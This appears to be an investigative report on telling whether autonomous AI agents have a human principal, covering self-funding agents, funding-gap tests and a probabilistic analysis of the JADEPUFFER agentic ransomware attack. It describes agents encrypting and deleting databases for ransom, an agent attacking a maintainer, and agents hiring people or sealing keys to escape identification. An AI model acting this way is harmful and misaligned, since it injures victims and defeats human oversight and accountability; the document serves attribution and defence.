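People can stop an Automaton in several ways. An article carried by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, compares the open-source code to a robot's body and Conway's commercial services to its charging station, bank account and phone line. Conway could presumably cut off an agent that depends on those services. Somebody who runs the code on their own computer can turn the computer off. Automatons also check GitHub for updates, so whoever controls the official code may be able to change the behavior of many Automatons. That person would be worth interviewing even if they had never paid for the agent in question or had any contact with it.

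### The OpenClaw agent that bought a server

Roland Bewick, a developer at the Bitcoin wallet company Alby, gave a wallet to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The podcast notes *Self-Custody for You and Your AI* describe how the agent rented a server from LNVPS, funded a child agent and bought AI credits from PayPerQ. It paid in bitcoin over the Lightning network, which handles small, fast payments. Neither LNVPS nor PayPerQ required identity documents.

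Bewick probably supplied the first money. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can buy what it needs without a person's help, but not that it can earn money. In an interview with the podcast host Jake, Bewick described using the system as a personal assistant that can start new agents to handle email, GitHub and research.

Bewick could almost certainly have stopped it. Alby's *Bitcoin Payments in OpenClaw* explains how owners connect a wallet to their agent, and Alby's software can set a monthly budget for that connection. Lightning Labs' *The Agents Are Here and They Want to Transact* (2026) describes a similar cap on an agent's total spending. An agent with a capped budget can run only as long as its owner keeps funding it.

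An investigator who didn't know this background could easily have misread the records. The server company and the seller of AI credits had no identity document for the customer, and the orders came from software. Individual Lightning payments don't normally appear on the public blockchain. Yet the agent worked for a named person who used it every day. Bewick wants agents to have their own accounts partly so that their activity isn't tied to their owners' names, which is a legitimate reason for the records to contain no name.

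### A funding-gap test

If investigators know roughly what an agent started with, earns and spends, they can check whether it could have paid its own way. The figures here are illustrative. An agent starts with $500, spends $20 a day and earns $5. It loses $15 a day, so its money lasts about 33 days. Investigators find it still running on day 90:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spending so far | 90 × $20 | $1,800 |
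| Known funds | $500 + 90 × $5 | $950 |
| Missing | $1,800 − $950 | $850 |

If the wallet still holds money, investigators add that amount to the gap. The missing $850 must have come from a sponsor, from income they haven't seen, or from theft.

Money from sponsors, customers and theft tends to leave different records. A sponsor's payments often come from one or two wallets, arrive when the agent's balance is low, and buy nothing in return. Customers' payments are more likely to come from many wallets and to match work the agent delivered. Stolen money should match somebody's loss. But a sponsor can pose as a customer by ordering work they don't need, so investigators should check whether the agent's best customer also supplied its first $500.

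The gap may also come from a mistake in the estimate of the agent's costs. If the agent spent $10.50 a day instead of $20, its known funds would have covered all 90 days. It could have switched to a cheaper model when its money ran low, or used a stolen API key and left the key's owner with the bill. The test also fails if the agent had a second wallet that investigators don't know about.

A sponsor isn't always the person who launched the agent. Hu and Fangting (2026) point out in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, that anyone can revive a bankrupt blockchain agent by sending it money, even decades later. Someone who pays regularly can usually stop the agent by ending the payments, and so has some of a principal's power. A stranger who sends $50 once, out of curiosity, may have no influence over it.

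Investigators can also reverse the test and look for money missing from a profitable agent. If the agent had earned $50 a day, it should have $3,200 on day 90 ($500 plus 90 days at a net $30). If its wallet holds only $200, the agent may have spent the other $3,000 on copies of itself, but a transfer to a wallet later used to pay for someone's holiday would be strong evidence that a person benefits.

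One large theft would make the test useless. If the freight agent kept $100,000 of ransom money, it could spend $20 a day for more than 13 years without a gap appearing. Investigators would then learn more by finding out who else took a share of the ransom.

### What the records would look like

An agent that funds itself can still have a principal, just as an employee who brings in more than their salary can still have a boss. The table therefore compares an agent that a person pays for or directs with an agent that funds itself and has no principal.

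| Record | More expected with a human principal | More expected with a self-funding agent that has no principal | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Somebody recovers a password or updates contact details from a phone | New accounts only at companies that software can sign up to, all opened from the agent's server | An old sign-up in the name of whoever launched the agent, or in an invented name |
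| Model access | Top-ups from a personal card, new instructions typed by a person | The agent's wallet buys small amounts of credit as the balance runs low | Calls at all hours, access through a reseller |
| Hosting | Sign-ins from a home connection, messages to customer support | The agent renews the server itself and moves to a cheaper one when it is short of money | A paid invoice, automatic renewal |
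| Command link | Messages that change the goal or ask for a share of the money | Orders from customers, messages between copies, and nothing else | Beacons, checks for software updates |
| Wallet | Top-ups unrelated to any sale, withdrawals for personal spending | Customers' payments come in, suppliers' payments go out, and the surplus stays put or funds copies | First funding from an exchange, valid signatures |

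Most entries in the self-funding column would also appear if a person had launched the agent and was letting the profits build up. The entries in the principal column are more useful because an agent with no principal would rarely produce them. Even these can mislead, since an agent could pay somebody to phone customer support.

An investigator also has to decide whether a customer is a principal. Suppose a self-funding agent breaks into companies and sells what it finds. Somebody who buys a stolen file from its catalogue is only a customer, but somebody who pays it to break into a particular freight company has chosen the target, and is a principal for that job even if they have never had access to the server. Investigators would be able to tell the two apart from the text of the order, so they shouldn't dismiss customers' messages.

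### What investigators lose and what remains

If agents start paying their own way, investigators will lose two of their best leads. They won't find a sponsor's card or regular transfers from a sponsor's exchange account, because the agent won't need them. If nobody takes the profits, they also won't find a personal cash-out, such as money spent on a car or a flat.

Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules didn't anticipate software that makes transactions with no human involved. Allen and colleagues explain that US rules have mainly applied where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Since 2013, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau has treated exchanges as regulated businesses, but not people who only use cryptocurrency. An agent that earns and spends cryptocurrency may never deal with a company that has to check its identity.

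Allen and colleagues also describe how prosecutors have tried to extend those rules. In cases against developers of the mixer Tornado Cash, prosecutors based their argument on the work of keeping the service running rather than on who first wrote the code. That argument requires an operator, and Allen and colleagues ask who that would be when an agent funds, deploys and runs the service itself.

Even when an agent pays its own way, the blockchain would still show its first funding, which may lead to whoever launched it. The exchange's file on that person may not last as long. If an agent has run for ten years, investigators might trace the first payment to an exchange that has since closed or deleted the customer's documents.

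Suppliers would still have records, because the agent has to run on some machine and get its model from somewhere. A host's records can show when the rental began, the address the order came from and the wallet that paid. If the agent moves to a new host, the payment from its wallet may reveal where it went. Suppliers can also interrupt the service and see who objects. An agent that runs its model locally needs no model provider, but somebody still has to supply the chips and electricity.

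Customers can say what they bought, how they found the agent and whether they dealt with a person. A customer who asked for a refund might have received a call from someone who sounded annoyed about losing the money. That would be useful evidence that a person had a financial interest, though the voice could be synthetic. Honest customers are more likely than the agent to have paid from an account in their own name, so investigators have people to interview even when the agent's accounts contain no names.

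### When the person who launched the agent leaves

Qu and colleagues use the term "launch-and-detach" for cases where an agent can fund, move and adapt itself without its developer. The developer may still be alive, reachable and able to stop the agent. Hu and Fangting consider what happens if the developer dies. Nothing on the blockchain shows the death, because the agent keeps working and payments from the wallet continue.

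An agent that has outlived its principal has been called "feral", like a domestic animal that has returned to the wild. An agent can also lose its principal without anyone dying. Somebody who loses the only key that controls an agent may be willing to help the police but can no longer stop it. An online organisation that controls an agent can also break up, leaving nobody to direct or stop it. In these cases investigators might correctly identify who launched the agent, even though it no longer has a principal.

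The surplus can help distinguish an owner who is still watching the agent from one who has gone. If the agent sends its owner $100 every Friday, the payments may continue automatically after the owner's death, so they aren't evidence that anyone is alive. Whether someone spends the money is more informative. If somebody spent each payment within days for a year and the money then sat untouched for six months, the owner may have died, lost the key or gone to prison. Investigators could compare the date of the last withdrawal with death records and with the last sign-in to the owner's other accounts.

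An agent can also look more independent than it is. Willison (2026) thought the MJ Rathbun agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection of its code by publishing an attack on the maintainer. Someone who saw only its posts could have assumed that nobody was in contact with it, but the operator later claimed to have been supervising it.

### People who pose as autonomous agents

A criminal may pretend that an agent is acting alone to avoid blame, and a promoter may do so to sell a cryptocurrency connected with the agent. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence of Autonomous* reports on a study of more than 1,900 projects. Most platforms that advertised AI agents showed no clear evidence that the agents traded on their own, although the connected tokens were worth over $3 billion in total.

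A lack of clear evidence doesn't prove that people were secretly making the trades, since a real agent's decisions may not be visible from outside. But there was money to be made from claiming autonomy. Token holders lost $191.7 million overall, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. Investigators should therefore treat such a claim as advertising until they have checked it.

If an agent really chose a trade, the model provider's log should show a model reply specifying that trade just before it happened. If the log contains no such reply, a person or an ordinary script probably chose the trade. A large bill for model calls doesn't prove that an agent was in charge, because an imposter could run a model in the background for show. The content and timing of the replies have to match what the supposed agent did.

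Investigators can also check whether the agent kept working during outages at its model provider. If its only known model goes offline for three hours and the agent continues to answer complicated questions, somebody may be typing the answers. The agent could also have switched to a backup model, which investigators may be able to confirm from its settings or payments. An agent that stops answering during every outage is more likely to be run by an AI.

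A person may also make only the important decisions and leave the rest to an agent. The agent could write all the public posts and handle the customers while its owner chooses the trades from a phone. Most of the records would then correctly indicate automation, and investigators could miss the few sign-ins and messages that show who is directing the money.

### Agents that hire people

An agent that hires people can fill the records with real names, none of which belongs to a principal. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. An agent with money could pay one person to open a hosting account, another to collect a parcel and a third to show their face for an identity check. Each would appear in the records as a customer or recipient.

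Hu and Fangting draw on Krook's work on an "AI criminal mastermind" that plans a crime and divides it into harmless-looking jobs. A courier, for example, may know only that a package has to go from a station to a hotel. The workers might not know enough about the plan to be guilty of the crime, and a court can't convict the agent. If a person gave the agent the plan, that person may be the only one the law can hold fully responsible, but investigators could waste weeks on the courier before they start looking for that person.

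A hired worker and a principal usually have different relationships to the money:

| | Hired worker | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Money in | A small fee for one job | A share of the profits, or whatever is left over |
| Money out | None, or expenses that the agent repays | First funding, top-ups |
| Messages | Receives instructions | Gives instructions, asks about results |
| After the job | Has no further access | Can still get into the accounts or stop the agent |

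These differences are weaker if the principal takes payment disguised as wages. A worker who always gets the job, earns far more than the others and has access to the agent's server deserves a closer look.

The student in the freight case would be a better witness than someone an agent hired online, because she met the programmer and could describe him. An online worker may have exchanged messages only with the agent, and so may not know whether a person was behind it. The platform could still show which wallet paid for the job, what other jobs the same customer posted and which network address the customer used. None of this would establish that the agent acted alone, because a programmer could tell an agent to do the hiring.

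Requiring every agent to have a registered owner wouldn't solve the problem. Hu and Fangting imagine a 2035 rule that gives every blockchain agent a human owner and an heir, who takes over when a public registry records the owner's death. They then look for ways to defeat it. Criminals could take an agent by bribing officials to declare its living owner dead, or kill the owner to trigger the transfer. An agent could hire people to pass the identity checks, then name one of these false identities as its heir. The registry would then list a verified owner who had no real control over the agent.

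This is fiction, but ordinary identity checks already have the same weakness. To find out whether the person who passed the check is in charge, investigators have to ask what that person was paid, what they knew and what they could stop.

### Keys sealed in secure hardware

If a person and an agent both have a wallet's key, a valid signature doesn't show which of them made a payment. Secure hardware could help rule the person out. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. A program can create a wallet key there and never release it. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact code it is running.

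Developers already use this arrangement. Hu and Fangting describe Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents run in such hardware and have their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Some have survived and others have gone extinct. Qu and colleagues consider most such systems fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually the sale of meme coins, which are joke tokens.

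An attestation could be strong evidence that no person can sign with the key, but only if investigators can establish several things about the code and the chip:

- The program created the key inside the hardware, has no way to export it, and had none when it created the key.
- The program contains no command that lets an owner withdraw the money.
- Nobody can install a new version that adds such a command and still uses the same key.
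- The chip has no flaw that would let somebody extract the key, and its manufacturer didn't keep a copy of the secret that signs attestations.

Investigators need to read the code to check the first three. Allen and colleagues note that an attestation identifies a program without showing whether it is trustworthy. If the developer won't publish the code, an AI model running in the same kind of hardware could inspect it and report its findings without revealing the code. But somebody could write a hidden withdrawal command to fool that model, and Allen and colleagues treat the reliability of such audits as an open question.

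Even a perfectly sealed key wouldn't rule out that a person controls the money. The programmer could message the agent and tell it to pay a certain address, and the agent would sign the payment with a key the programmer has never seen. A stranger might do the same with a deceptive message. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, said in the University of Bern's announcement that combining crypto and AI naively "can be like soldering Jell-O". The hardware can reliably enforce a program's rules, but those rules may let a model choose the payments, and people can influence the model.

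To show that nobody directs the payments, investigators would also need a complete record of what reached the agent. A program that accepts no messages and publishes every input would make this much easier. But most useful agents have to read web pages and customers' messages, and any of these could contain an instruction from the principal.

A sealed key is also weak evidence of why somebody sealed it. One developer may want to reassure customers that nobody can steal their money, while another may want to be able to tell the police that the agent acted alone. If 20% of operators who steer their agents sealed the key, and 30% of those who launch an agent and leave it alone did, finding a sealed key would raise the odds that the operator left the agent alone, rather than steered it, by a factor of only 1.5.

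If the freight agent's ransom were in such a wallet, the hosting company could switch off the server, but the police and the programmer might still be unable to get the money out. The police could ask the issuer to freeze the ransom if it were in a stablecoin, but bitcoin has no issuer, so a bitcoin ransom might stay in the wallet permanently.

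## Weighing the records together

The sealed wallet key in the last example raised the odds of one explanation by a factor of only 1.5, which isn't enough to settle a case by itself. Investigators usually have several records of about that strength, some of which conflict, and they can calculate the combined effect with simple arithmetic.

### Multiplying the odds

A record's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the record if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the rival is true. A ratio above 1 favours the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

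Investigators also need prior odds, which express how much more probable one hypothesis was than the other before anyone looked at these records. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior odds:

> posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

Odds of 4 to 1 mean that the first hypothesis is four times as probable as its rival. If there are no other explanations, the first hypothesis has a probability of 80%. In general, odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a probability of *x* ÷ (*x* + 1).

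The rule works only if an investigator calculates each new ratio taking the earlier records as given. If the student in the freight case lent the programmer her passport and her card on the same afternoon, the investigator who has already found her name on the hosting account learns very little from finding it on the bill.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026 Sysdig reported that an AI agent had broken into a company's systems, wrecked its databases and demanded a ransom. Sysdig named the attacker JADEPUFFER. Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, gives the details in *JADEPUFFER* (2026).

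The agent got in through a server running Langflow, using a flaw that Langflow's developers had fixed more than a year earlier. It searched the server for passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and installed a beacon that contacted a control server every 30 minutes. Its real target was a separate server with a MySQL database, where it logged in with root credentials, which give full control. Sysdig didn't see the agent take those credentials from the victim and doesn't know where they came from.

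On the second server, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and deleted the originals. It left a ransom note with a Bitcoin address and a Proton Mail address, then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already backed up the data to a staging server, but Sysdig found no sign that this server had received anything.

The agent's code displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so Clark concludes that the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The key could still be in the model provider's log if the agent read that output. It evidently read the output of its other commands, because it kept correcting its mistakes.

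The Proton address had never appeared in a threat database, a victims' forum or an abuse report. One would expect the same of a new mailbox, whoever opened it, or of an address the model made up.

### An address from the documentation

The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example. Bitcoin Wiki's *Invoice address* and the documentation site Bitcoin Design both use it to illustrate addresses that begin with 3. It is also a working address, with 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoins received. Somebody, or a program, moves each deposit out immediately, and the balance is zero.

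Clark offers two possible explanations. One is that the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger who receives any money people send there by mistake. The other is that the operator may have given the agent a real wallet whose address happens to match the example. Clark couldn't decide between them because Sysdig had no access to the agent's prompt or settings.

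The first reading is far more likely. An address of this type encodes a 160-bit number, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ addresses, so a new wallet will not match a published example by chance. The second reading would be true only if the operator were one of the few people who already controlled the wallet in the documentation. Clark doesn't list a third possibility, that a person copied the address into a template as a placeholder and forgot to replace it.

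Anyone who traced the 46 bitcoins would therefore probably find a stranger's name, even if they traced every step correctly. A deposit shortly after the attack might show that the victim had paid, but it wouldn't help identify the attacker.

### Clark's statement that a person was involved

In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said that a person had set up the operation, provided the control and staging servers, and chosen the victim. News coverage often described the attack as fully autonomous, and the AI-generated summary in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, says the agent did its damage "without human intervention". The two accounts are compatible if somebody launched the agent and then left it to run.

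The published evidence for Clark's statement is thin. The only supporting fact in CyberScoop's article is that the root credentials came from outside the victim's environment. CyberScoop infers that a person had obtained them in an earlier break-in. That is plausible, but the agent could also have stolen them in an earlier session that Sysdig didn't see.

The staging server is even weaker evidence. Its address appears only in the comment about the backup, so the model may have invented the server along with the backup. Nothing in Sysdig's report shows who chose the victim. Clark may have had unpublished evidence, or may have assumed that somebody must have done these things. That assumption is reasonable for AI attacks in general, but it isn't a finding about this attack.

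Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, also thinks that a person directed the agent. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he argues that the unsaved key and the missing payment address look like the work of an amateur, who might well fail to check such things. But an agent with nobody checking its work could make the same mistakes, so they don't show whether a person or the agent was careless.

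No victim, police force or other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account when The Decoder published *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation*. The article also notes that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. That gives the company a motive to emphasise the automation, though Clark played it down when speaking to reporters.

### The attacker comes back

In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) reported on 20 July that the attacker had returned to the same Langflow server. This time it brought a compiled program, ENCFORGE, which encrypts about 180 file types, including AI models and training data. When the program failed to download, the agent spent about five and a half minutes writing and correcting scripts to get it onto the host machine another way.

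| | June attack | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Displayed once, never saved | Locked with a public key, so the holder of the matching private key could recover the files |
| Payment | The example Bitcoin address | No address; victims must email for instructions |
| Contact | A Proton address | The same Proton address, built into the program |
| Control server | One in the Netherlands | A new one on Google Cloud, though the attack came from the same Dutch address |
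| Data theft | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

Clark considers the Proton address the strongest link between the attacks, but an imitator could have copied it because Sysdig had published it on 1 July. An imitator who wanted money would have had little reason to do so, since victims would have written to someone else's mailbox. The source address is harder to copy, and together the two addresses are good evidence that the same operation carried out both attacks.

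These records are weaker evidence that a person was running the operation. An agent could keep an email address in its memory and write a program like ENCFORGE. Clark infers a campaign against several targets from two task labels, "gcp_test" and "gcp_h1", but the agent used both on the same machine, the first for a trial run and the second for the real one.

The July attack gives investigators better leads than the first. Google should have a customer file, a bill and an audit log for the new control server, although the customer may be a victim whose account somebody hijacked. Proton might be able to tell police whether the mailbox exists and when somebody last used it. Police can also write to the mailbox themselves, since victims now have to contact it for payment instructions.

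### Sixty to one

Suppose investigators want to compare two explanations of the June attack. In the first, a person set it up. In the second, an agent without a principal set it up, getting its own server and credentials and choosing its own victim. The figures below are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Record | Probability if a person set up the attack | Probability if an agent without a principal did | Likelihood ratio |
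|---|---|---|---|
| Control server | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Root credentials from an unknown source | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Unusable payment address | 10% | 20% | 1/2 |

A person planning an extortion attack would usually arrange a control server, while an agent with no money might have to do without one. A person can also buy stolen credentials or reuse them from an earlier attack. The payment address is weak evidence that a person was behind the operation, because somebody who wants a ransom will normally provide a wallet, but an agent that pays its own bills also needs money.

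If the prior odds are 20 to 1 that a person set up the attack, the posterior odds are 20 × 3 × 2 × 1/2, or 60 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. If the prior odds are even, the same records make the posterior odds 3 to 1, or 75%.

The calculation leaves out the unsaved key because both explanations involve a model writing code that nobody checked, so the key's likelihood ratio is close to 1. It also leaves out a third explanation, that the agent belonged to an organisation that never ordered the attack, as happened at Hugging Face. A ransom note makes this explanation less likely, but investigators who took the explanation seriously would have to give it its own prior and likelihood ratios, and the 98% would fall.

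The 98% figure also doesn't establish whether the person steered the agent, because an operator who launched it and left would have needed the same server and credentials.

### Records with a common cause

The server and the credentials may both come from a stage of the operation that Sysdig didn't see. A person may have bought them together from a criminal supplier, or the agent may have spent a week acquiring them. Once investigators have counted the server as evidence about who prepared the attack, the credentials may add no further evidence on that question.

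Dropping the second ratio gives 20 × 3 × 1/2, or 30 to 1, which is still 97%. With even prior odds, the result is 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The credentials may raise the odds, but by less than a factor of 2.

Clark's first report lists "four independent lines of evidence" that an AI model drove the attack: explanatory comments throughout the code, a fix sent 31 seconds after a failed login, a response to text planted on the target, and the example Bitcoin address. A person pasting in scripts that a chatbot had written beforehand would also explain the comments and the address. Those two lines shouldn't count separately, because a model would have written both. The quick fix and the response to the planted text are much harder to explain that way, so they provide most of the evidence that a model drove the attack. None of the four is much evidence of whether the agent had a principal.

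In *People v. Collins* (1968), the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction after a prosecutor had multiplied assumed probabilities for six features of the robbers and their car, as if the features were independent. The prosecutor told the jury that a random couple had a one in 12 million chance of matching. Nobody had measured the six probabilities, and two of the features, a beard and a moustache, often go together.

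### Where the prior comes from

The three JADEPUFFER ratios multiply to only 3, so most of the 98% comes from the prior odds of 20 to 1, which are already a probability of 95%. Someone who started out thinking an agent without a principal was 20 times as likely as one with a principal would end up with a 13% probability that there was a principal.

| Prior odds that a person set up the attack | After all three records | Without the credentials |
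|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 98% | 97% |
| Even | 75% | 60% |
| 1 to 20 | 13% | 7% |

Solved cases are one source for a prior. After *n* cases with the same outcome, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the odds that the next case will turn out the same way at *n* + 1 to 1. If investigators had solved 19 comparable attacks and found a person behind every one, the rule would give odds of 20 to 1 that a person was behind the next. The rule assumes that the investigators had no idea of the rate beforehand and that the new case resembles the old ones.

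Solved cases are a biased sample, however. An investigator can close a case by finding a person, but it is hard to prove that there is no one to find. If agents without principals did carry out some attacks, those cases would tend to remain unsolved, and a count of solved cases would make such agents look rarer than they are.

Incident databases can't replace account, infrastructure and payment records. A count of attacks "without human intervention" would include the OECD's entry for JADEPUFFER, although Clark says a person set up the attack.

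Investigators can also consider what AI agents are able to do. For now, the limited evidence of agents supporting themselves favours a high prior probability that a person is behind an operation. Agents' abilities may change, so an investigator in 2028 shouldn't reuse a prior from 2026.

Whatever its source, the prior must not include evidence covered by the ratios. If Clark's belief in a human organiser rests on the credentials, using that belief as the prior and then multiplying by 2 for the credentials counts them twice.

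### When a missing record counts

Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio too, and its size depends on how good the search was.

Suppose the police get the hosting company's full file on JADEPUFFER's control server and search it for traces of a person, such as a sign-in from a home connection or a call to customer support. Suppose also that the search has a 90% chance of finding such traces if a person is behind the operation, and never mistakes software for a person. An empty result then has a 10% chance if there is a person and a 100% chance if there isn't, a ratio of 1/10. The odds of 60 to 1 that there is a person become 6 to 1, or 86%. With even prior odds, 3 to 1 becomes 0.3 to 1, or 23%.

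If the search had only a 10% chance of success, because the company deletes most of its logs after a week, the ratio would be 9/10. The odds would fall from 60 to 1 to 54 to 1, which is still a probability of 98%.

Sysdig recovered no instructions from a person to the agent, but it had almost no chance of finding any because it couldn't access the prompt or the tasking channel. Their absence is therefore almost no evidence that the agent acted without a person behind it. The lack of evidence of data theft is more informative. Sysdig was capturing the agent's commands as they passed through the Langflow server, so a large transfer to the staging server would probably have left some trace. This is a fair reason to doubt the claimed backup, but not a person's involvement, since an extortionist can lie about having copies.

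Several searches may also come up empty for the same reason. If the operator used a relay for everything, the host, the mail company and the domain registrar would all fail to find a home address, and multiplying three ratios of 1/10 would greatly exaggerate the evidence that nobody was there.

### Confidence levels and standards of proof

Intelligence agencies state how probable a judgement is separately from how well supported it is. Under the US intelligence community's analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. A confidence level of low, moderate or high rates the basis for the judgement, including the quality of the sources and how far they corroborate one another. Under the standards, analysts are not supposed to put a probability term and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

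By these definitions, an analyst who accepted the 20 to 1 prior could call it almost certain that a person set up the JADEPUFFER attack. The analyst should have low confidence in that judgement, since it depends on a guess about the prior and on one company's account. Security companies use similar terms but don't all define them the same way. Hunt.io, for example, reported "low-to-medium confidence" that the attacker in Thailand spoke Chinese.

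In most civil cases in the United States and England, a claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not, meaning its probability is above 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt and generally refuse to put a number on it. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer gives a rough figure. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

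A court has to decide whether the defendant set up the attack, while the 98% and 60% figures concern whether any person did. So 98% is not necessarily enough for a criminal conviction, or 60% to win a civil case. If investigators were 98% sure that there was a person and, assuming there was, 70% sure that it was the programmer, the probability that the programmer did it would be about 69%. The prosecution would also have to prove what the programmer intended.

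A lower standard is often enough to take the next step. A hosting company can suspend a server on suspicion, and police need only probable cause for a search warrant. The search may then turn up a record with a ratio of 100 or more, such as the private key for ENCFORGE on someone's laptop.

### Are the numbers false precision?

Nobody knows what share of agents without principals have a control server, so the 30% is a guess. Critics can fairly say that the calculation turns a few guesses into a result that looks like a measurement. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction partly because an expert had used likelihood ratios for shoe prints without firm enough data. A figure like "98%" might impress a jury even more than an expert's formula.

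Investigators who say a person was "clearly" behind an attack have weighed the records without showing how. If they write down a likelihood ratio of 2 for the credentials, a colleague can object that the agent might have stolen them earlier. Words can mislead too. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility" had meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

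Ranges deal with part of the problem. Suppose the ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 6 for the server, 1 to 4 for the credentials, and 1/5 to 1 for the address. Together the three records could then lower the odds to 0.3 times the prior or raise them to 24 times it:

| Prior odds | Least favourable ratios | Most favourable ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 86% | 99.8% |
| Even | 23% | 96% |

Investigators who can defend a prior of 20 to 1 in favour of a person don't need exact ratios, because even the least favourable ones leave a person much more likely. Those who start with even odds can't settle the question with these records, and they would learn more from Google's file on the second control server than from estimating the ratios more carefully.
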